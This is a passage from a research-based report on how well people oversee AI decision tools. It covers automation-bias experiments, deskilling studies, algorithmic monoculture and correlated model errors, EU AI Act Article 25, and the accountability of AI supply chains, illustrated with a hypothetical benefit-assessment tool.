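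*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on how AI errors affect radiologists' reading of mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In a smaller study, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers found was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would meet, and in Dratsch's nobody's treatment depended on the reading,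 so the size of the effect in ordinary work remains unknown.

AI errors can mislead even doctors who have been trained to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included this skill. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

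*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found the opposite failing. The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a trust game for money, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had.

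The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they did not follow either closely. When the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The advice still changed the results. Without AI, the professionals as a group favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they discriminated against women.

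In follow-up interviews and workshops, thirteen participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the tool. In Sterz's terms, they lacked fitting intentions and epistemic access as much as they lacked attention. An online series of paired choices only loosely resembles the work of a personnel department, and the interviewees were volunteers. But many real overseers get no warning that their tool discriminates, and in this study such a warning did not make people any less inclined to follow the tool's advice.

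Over-reliance and under-reliance can both come from the same weakness. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tended to decide better with AI than without it, but that on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. For example, in a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez also reviews, physicians scored 74% on difficult written cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

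In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues later looked for the reason in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues conclude that people rely on advice too little overall and also cannot tell good advice from bad well enough.

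They propose an arrangement that relies less on this ability. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In calculations from the same ten datasets, this was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in every one, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But on the cases that the AI got wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right. An authority that wants caseworkers to catch the tool's errors could therefore improve its overall accuracy but catch fewer of those errors. It would also have to pay someone to judge every claim independently, and a second person to decide the disagreements, which made up between 22% and 49% of cases in the datasets.

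Reserving human review for difficult cases does not stop people from accepting a model's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

Evidence from everyday practice is scarcer and, so far, less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. The two sets of notes were almost impossible to tell apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. However, this comparison does not measure whether doctors notice when an assessment is wrong.

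### Skill while the system is in use

An overseer must also be able to do the task herself, or she will have nothing to compare the tool's answer with. Researchers disagree about whether regular use of AI erodes this ability in colonoscopy, where a program marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using it routinely. The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń's team concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unassisted detection. Their caution is justified because, as Sánchez observes,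 a before-and-after comparison without randomisation cannot rule out a change in the patients or the season.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that last rate was no real change from the first. A modest loss remains possible, because it would fall within the study's margin of error and three of the inexperienced doctors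 did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

The two studies may not contradict each other. Budzyń's team measured unaided work during months when the same doctors were using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian team measured it after the AI had gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once the AI is removed. That would be good news for medicine but rather less so for oversight, since skill would then be at its lowest while the system is running and somebody is supposed to be checking it. (Whether people can take the work back after a shutdown is a separate difficulty.)

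A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' detection of polyps without AI held steady after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Finding polyps is also a visual skill, and a caseworker's knowledge of the benefit rules may not fade or last in the same way.

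### Does a weak check do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022), Ben Green disputes the idea that an overseer who misses many errors is still better than none. Many policies let a government use an algorithm if a human has some oversight of the final decision, on the assumption that this person will protect the public from the algorithm's mistakes. If people cannot do that, Green argues, the policy relieves governments of scrutiny and leaves the faults in place. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and called for institutions to gather evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it.

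This could happen with the benefit tool. A councillor asks what protects claimants from wrong refusals, and the head of service truthfully replies that a caseworker checks every claim. At the invented rates above, four of the ten errors still go out each day. Without that answer, the councillor might have asked for a better tool, or for no tool at all.

Green's argument depends on two factual claims. The first is that overseers miss too many errors, and the experiments give this considerable but uneven support. The second is that a human check makes officials less demanding about the algorithm itself, which is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

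Weak oversight can also harm the overseer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the person nearest to the failure may take the blame, while the technology and the company that made it are protected. Passi and Singh apply the phrase to users of AI agents who are better placed to take the blame for harm than to prevent it.

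Sterz and colleagues' conditions explain why this is unfair. They think causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. A caseworker with two minutes and no view of the rent statement lacks epistemic access, so on this account she is not responsible for the wrong refusal, even if the signature on the letter implies that she is. Overseers seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment that people whose drone crashed when they had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than people who had a meaningful choice.

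An employer or a court may see it differently. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

Defenders of oversight reply that these failures come largely from conditions that providers and employers can change. Sterz and colleagues point to operators who did catch automated errors, and training in which people practise on wrong outputs before encountering them at work. They also suggest letting overseers form their own view before they see the system's output.

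Some experimental evidence supports changing the design. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians were better overseers partly because other models had already checked the recommendations. If all four models shared an error, the traffic light would presumably be green.

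Large trials show that people and AI can work well together on narrow tasks. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. This is strong evidence for combining radiologists with AI, but weaker evidence that radiologists can correct the AI's mistakes, because the trial measured how many cancers the programme found and not how many of those mistakes the radiologists corrected.

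The defenders' reply and Green's criticism are compatible on the main practical point that somebody should find out whether a particular arrangement works before a law or an authority relies on it. The obstacle, according to Langer, Lazar and Baum in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, is that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while experiments in every setting where people oversee AI would take a lot of resources.

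An authority could run a simple local test by slipping 50 wrong assessments into the caseworkers' queue and counting how many of them the caseworkers flag, along with how many correct ones. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that undue reliance on a machine is hard to prove without knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been. The test avoids this problem because the authority knows which assessments are wrong. If the caseworkers catch 30 of the 50, the estimated hit rate is 60%, though with so few errors the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 46% and 74%. The test will also tend to overestimate the usual hit rate, because planting errors makes them more common, and people miss fewer of the things they see often.

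Better screens, more time and good training cannot help an overseer spot a fault that does not show in a single case. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a program to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. The program missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians saw those alerts one patient at a time and could not judge how the program performed across a population. Researchers found the failure by reviewing the records of 38,455 hospital stays.

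## What changes when one model serves many users

The sepsis program's failures eventually showed up in hospital records, because the failures accumulated within the hospitals that used it. Other harms fall on people who deal with several organisations, each of which records only its own decisions.

Suppose five employers screen applicants with software, and each employer's tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the tools make their mistakes independently, all five reject the same qualified person once in 100,000 cases (0.1 multiplied by itself five times). If the tools share one model and err together, it happens once in ten. For 100,000 qualified people who each apply to all five employers, the results are:

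| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections at each employer | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | about 41,000 | 10,000 |
| People wrongly rejected by all five | 1 | 10,000 |

If an overseer at one of these employers re-examined every rejection without error, she would find 10,000 mistakes in either case. She would have no way of knowing whether the people her tool rejected were also rejected everywhere else.

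Sharing a model here concentrates mistakes on fewer people without adding any. That is worse if a person's fifth rejection hurts more than their first. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that it typically does, because a first acceptance matters more to an applicant than a second.

### Counting the people whom every system fails

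"Algorithmic monoculture" is the usual name for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend it to systems that are merely similar, for instance because their makers used the same training data. They call the harm that may follow "outcome homogenisation", meaning that the same individuals or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. For individuals, they measure it as

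H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

where f₁ to fₖ are the systems' separate failure rates. H is 1 if failures coincide only as often as chance predicts. In the five-employer case with a shared model it is 0.1 ÷ 0.00001, or 10,000.

Toups and colleagues compared observed and expected failures for commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on eleven datasets of text, images and speech. In every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the systems got 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings wrong. If those errors were independent, all three systems would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings. They actually failed together on 12.9%, so H, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures, was about 5. On a set of spoken commands, H was roughly 260,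 yet all three systems failed on only 1% of recordings. A high H can therefore involve little harm if the systems are accurate, so a regulator would need to know both H and how often all the systems fail together.

H also does not adjust for how hard each case is. Every system might fail on a muffled recording, even if the systems have nothing in common. Toups and colleagues left difficulty out deliberately, because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another or for a person. A high H therefore does not prove that sharing caused the common failures. Bommasani and Creel's team tested the effect of sharing directly. Models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source, although error rates hardly changed. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities,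 models built from scratch had more homogeneous outcomes than models built on a shared one.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics used several hundred models, but an applicant could play the games only once every 330 days, so different models often scored an applicant on the same game results.

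Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them, which in practice usually meant rejection. If each position had independently turned down the average 42% of applications, the figure would have been about 3%. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about twenty people, got no recommendation. The researchers also re-analysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which probably had little screening software in common. In that experiment, rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently.

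When pymetrics scored 939 applicants on 495 of its models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But people apply to only a handful of jobs. In a simulation of a somewhat wider search, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. Some applicants may have been rejected every time because they were unsuited to all the jobs. The study does not show how many rejections were mistakes, because the researchers had no separate measure of the applicants' ability.

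### A better tool and worse hires

Employers can lose from monoculture too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either has its own human evaluator rank the candidates or uses an algorithm's ranking. The human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

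Invented numbers show what can go wrong. Let three candidates be worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. Suppose that human evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which every wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking less likely, the average value of a firm's hire is:

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
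|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose it and end up with 6.18, when they could have had 6.21. The firm that hires second has to take the runner-up from a ranking its rival has already used, whereas a human evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates afresh.

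Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must still be better, on average, than the second choice. And a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm would prefer its own human evaluator. It would prefer the algorithm if the algorithm were nearly perfect, so at some accuracy in between it is indifferent. At that accuracy, if both firms switched to human evaluators, each would face a weaker competitor and both would hire better people.

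The theorem shows that such a range of accuracy exists, but the range may be narrow. In the example, the loss is about half a percent, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first slightly more than 60.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The loss also depends on competition for the same people, and local authorities do not compete for claimants, so this loss is not a reason for them to avoid a shared benefit tool.

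### Different models, similar mistakes

Choosing a model from another company protects an employer from shared errors less than one might expect, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The study compared 71 language models in pairs on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second set of 12,032 questions, which usually had more options, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of who made them. As models become more accurate, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike.

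Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, though some of them may have been unsuitable. If the employers' choices had been unrelated, about 0.3% would have got no interview.

Later studies found that models' errors also overlap in forecasting and estimation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between small models' errors in rough numerical estimates, using measures that extreme items do not distort. Models from the same family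 were not clearly more alike than models from different families. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error, but removing the 5.5% of items with doubtful answers changed the average error only slightly.

Polling many models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models is worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

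Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 8.1%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail together, because two groups can have the same error rates and correlations but different rates of shared failure.

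Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing supplier may achieve so little. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and counted the cases in which two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

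Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. For two models that each accept 10% of false claims, that change would reduce false agreement from 4.2% to 3.3%. Full independence would reduce it to 1%. Halving both error rates while leaving ρ at 0.36 would reduce it more than mixing families, to 2.0%. In the data, mixing families lowered false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the internal activity and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

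These results matter to an authority that pays for a second model to check the first. When both models approve a refusal, a caseworker can be less sure it is right than if two independent reviewers had approved it. The results also matter to claimants, who normally apply to only one authority but can appeal a refusal. If the appeals office uses software built on Company A's model, or on a rival's model with similar weaknesses, a family may lose twice for the same reason.

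### The case for sharing

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think that critics have exaggerated the danger. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job however the firms rank them. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are, but not how many there are. They also doubt that sharing an algorithm makes a whole social group more likely to be shut out, since that depends on the available algorithms' biases.

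Their argument works when the number of places is fixed. They accept that if firms hired everyone above a set score, separate algorithms would get more people hired. Benefits are closer to this case, because an authority is supposed to pay everyone who qualifies, and wrongly refusing one family does not lead to an award for another.

A shared model may also be better than the alternatives. Suppose one shared tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants, while five separate tools each reject 10%. Out of 100,000 people who apply everywhere, the shared tool shuts out 2,000 completely and the separate tools shut out one. But the separate tools make 50,000 wrongful rejections in total, compared with 10,000 for the shared tool. The separate tools are preferable only if being shut out everywhere adds at least twenty times the harm of one ordinary rejection, which is conceivable if it leads to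 years of unemployment. For benefit claimants, who can apply to only one authority, the more accurate shared tool is clearly better, at least until the appeal. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, too, employers hired the strongest applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models chosen at random.

Pooling test results makes rare faults easier to find. If each of two hundred authorities checks 500 claims, a fault that affects one claim in 5,000 will probably not appear in any given authority's sample. It should appear about twenty times in the combined 100,000 claims, and Company B could then correct it for everyone at once. A bad update or an outage would also affect everyone at once. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find when outcomes depend on one algorithm rather than many.

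The pymetrics records show that a central check can miss racial disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, the company recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. That passes the American "four-fifths" test, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. When Bommasani and Bana's team looked at positions separately, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Pymetrics had the data for both calculations, but an earlier study by its researchers had reported only the pooled results.

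Corrections may also fail to reach the people who need them most. Toups and colleagues followed the commercial systems over three years and found that, when one system improved, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that all its competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system for judging whether a text is positive or negative corrected 303 errors on one dataset, all on texts that at least one of its two competitors had judged correctly.

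The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a shared hiring platform may stop showing her, and then nobody finds out that she was good. With separate systems, she is more likely to get a chance somewhere. In their simulations, users who shared all their information failed to identify the better of two options more often than users divided into separate groups. Some errors will therefore be missing from the records an overseer checks, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to show that the tool was wrong.

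### When a model gets a new purpose

Reuse also puts models in settings where nobody has tested them, and good results in one setting are a poor guide to results in another. For example, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims that two models had both accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 64% to 66% of the time on unfamiliar datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

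An AI system's purpose can change without any engineering. A public authority might buy a general office assistant to draft letters, and its caseworkers might start pasting in benefit claims and asking whether to pay them. Deciding who is eligible for public benefits is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so someone is now accountable for a high-risk system, even though no company intended to sell one.

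Article 25 of the Act determines who that is. In the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, as a reseller of Company B's tool might. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
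- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This explicitly includes general-purpose systems, and it is the rule that could catch the authority with the office assistant.

According to the definitions reproduced in the annotated edition *Article 25*, a substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). It must also affect the system's compliance or change the purpose for which the system was assessed.

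The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider with information, reasonable technical access and other assistance. The 2026 amendment specifies that, where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

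These rules suit a product with a definite job. If a company sells software for sorting post and a hospital uses it to sort patients by urgency, the change of purpose is obvious. The rules fit general-purpose systems less well, and the first difficulty is the term "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. But it also defines a general-purpose system as one that can serve a variety of purposes. If a company advertises its system as able to help with "any document", it is unclear whether using it to assess a benefit claim changes the intended purpose or falls within it.

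A company can also claim the exemption easily, by adding one sentence to its chatbot's terms that forbids high-risk uses. Even if the chatbot has millions of users, the company then has no duty to help anyone who uses it that way regardless. The authority would have all the duties of a provider without the documents or access it needs to carry them out. It can fairly be argued that a company should not have to support uses it has forbidden. Even a cooperative company can disclose only the failures it knows about, and if it has never tried its assistant on rent statements, it may have nothing useful to report.

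Company A's position differs because it supplies Company B with a model, not a finished system. Company B is therefore the provider of the benefit tool from the start, without any change of purpose. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that Company B needs to comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, but a small firm may have little power to insist on them when its supplier serves thousands of other customers.

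Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from paragraph 4, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The maker of a free open-weight model therefore seems to need a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, even though those companies can download the model without contacting the maker.

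## What company ownership puts out of a deployer's reach

Article 25 can require Company A to share information with Company B, but the model still runs on Company A's computers. Suppose Company A replaces it overnight with a newer version that reads tenancy agreements less well. The next morning, caseworkers in two hundred authorities open the same screens as before, and a few see more odd refusals than usual. Neither the caseworkers nor their employers can look up whether the model has changed or go back to the old one. Company B may be able to do both, depending on its contract and on how it connected its tool to the model.

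### A chain of unequal partners

Cobbe and colleagues describe four features of AI supply chains that help explain this. Different organisations produce, deploy and use a system, and each depends on the others. The organisations involved, and the data flows between them, keep changing. The largest providers sell in many markets and control several stages of production. More and more chains run through a few of these providers.

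The partners depend on each other unequally. Company A has thousands of customers and would hardly notice losing one, whereas Company B cannot assess a single claim without a model. A provider in Company A's position can offer standard terms and refuse to negotiate. Deployers also inherit the faults of the systems they build on. If a facial recognition service works badly for some groups of people, every product that relies on it has the same weakness, and the firms selling those products may notice that something is wrong without knowing which component is causing the problem.

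The changing data flows make it harder to find which company caused an error. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' examples, a service that detects a face in a video calls a second service to identify the person, and a third may then be called to raise an alert. If no face appears, the other two services are not called. The benefit tool might send handwritten letters to a text-recognition company and typed ones straight to the model. A list of suppliers made at purchase would then not show which companies had handled a particular claim.

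Something similar now happens inside single products. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documents on OpenAI's models in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*. OpenAI presents GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends each request to one or the other. Two similar questions can therefore go to different models without the user choosing either.

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract for business customers, OpenAI may not use a customer's content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. This partly updates the 2023 account by Cobbe and colleagues, who wrote that large providers could use their customers' data to test and refine their models, in effect getting customers to pay for some of the research. The restriction protects claimants' documents, but on similar terms Company A would not learn from the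 rent statements its model misreads unless Company B let it.

Consolidation has changed less. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the central companies and said OpenAI ran exclusively on Microsoft's cloud. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the controls that providers offer over models in use, and found OpenAI's models on Amazon's Bedrock platform as well as on Microsoft's. A customer can therefore buy the same model from more than one seller, but OpenAI still decides what the model is. Ansari describes four vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) facing thousands of developers and deployers. He chose those four himself, and left out Microsoft because its service largely repackages OpenAI's, so his evidence illustrates the concentration but doesn't measure it. Open-weight models fall outside this arrangement.

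### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see. The authority knows Company B and may know that Company B uses Company A's model, but it probably does not know who labelled the training data.

A provider knows how it trained and tested a model but not every way customers use it, while a deployer knows the use but not the training. Anyone assessing the risks to claimants needs to know both. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody in the supply chain has enough knowledge and control to assess or reduce the risks reliably, and they doubt that laws relying on risk management suit such chains. A model update may also make a sound assessment out of date.

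Their argument is conceptual, and later writers have mostly built on it instead of testing it. Balayn and Gürses (2024), in *Misguided*, imagine a plausible case in which a postal service gets its chatbot from the software company Salesforce, which uses an OpenAI model to run it. If Salesforce misses an update to that model, the chatbot might give nonsensical answers about missing parcels, or answer some groups of customers and not others. The postal service would see the complaints but might be unable to tell what had changed, where or when.

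More recent evidence suggests that providers can now see somewhat further down the chain, while customers can see less of what happens above them. According to Ansari, OpenAI by default keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse, and Google keeps them for 90 days under its standard arrangement. Both can trace a request to a customer's account. These measures are still weaker than the "know your customer" checks that banks make, which Cobbe and colleagues suggested as a way for providers to learn what their customers are doing. Afridi and colleagues found that OpenAI published substantial research reports on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but documented many later models through product pages, release notes and safety summaries. They compared public documents, so a large customer may get more information in private. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer can ask once a year for an independent auditor's report,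 but the report covers OpenAI's security, not whether a model reads tenancy agreements correctly.

Claimants have one legal tool for finding out who is further up the chain. Cobbe and colleagues point to a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that people have a right to know who has received their personal data. But if the authority does not know the recipients' names, it may tell a claimant only what kinds of organisation they are.

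*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) accepts that customers cannot demand enough scrutiny of a provider and proposes focusing most of the auditing effort on the finished application, which they control. An auditor first probes the model from outside with automated conversations, looking for harmful or easily manipulated behaviour. The auditor then tests the application with knowledge of its users, rules and setting, because the same flaw can be trivial in one application and serious in another. An authority could apply the second step to the benefit tool by submitting old claims with known answers, without asking Company A for anything. This would show that the tool misreads tenancy agreements, but it would not explain why or give the authority a way to repair the model. The authority would also have to repeat the test whenever the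 model changed.

### Who holds which power

The table shows how current practice would apply to the benefit tool if Company A offered terms like those of the large providers and Company B used the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's.

| Power | Company A | Company B | Local authority | Caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
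| Read logs | Requests and answers, usually for a limited time | Its own requests and answers, as far as its contracts with authorities allow | Its own case files, and whatever Company B passes on | The claim on her screen |
| Change instructions | Its own rules and filters | The tool's instructions | Only by asking Company B | No |
| Fix a model version | Decides which versions exist and for how long | Yes, until Company A's shutdown date | Only through its contract with Company B | No |
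| Restore an old version | Yes | Only while Company A still offers it | Only by asking Company B | No |
| Restrict uses | For all its customers | Within the tool | For its own staff | Can set the tool aside for one claim, if her employer allows it |
| End the service | For Company B, and so for every authority | For every authority | For itself | No |

OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default, but Ansari notes that it may approve a customer to have its content left out of them. On Google's platform, a customer can have requests and answers copied to its own database, but for other companies' models this works only if the customer has chosen a regional connection rather than a global one. Company B could lose a useful record because of a technical choice it made on the first day for unrelated reasons.

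Company B writes the instructions and sends them to the model with each claim. OpenAI offered a service that stored such instructions for customers, but scheduled it to end on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the instructions into their own code. OpenAI's list of retirements gives the same end date for its tools for testing models, and the company recommends other software instead. A provider can therefore withdraw both a model and the tools a customer uses to check it for changes.

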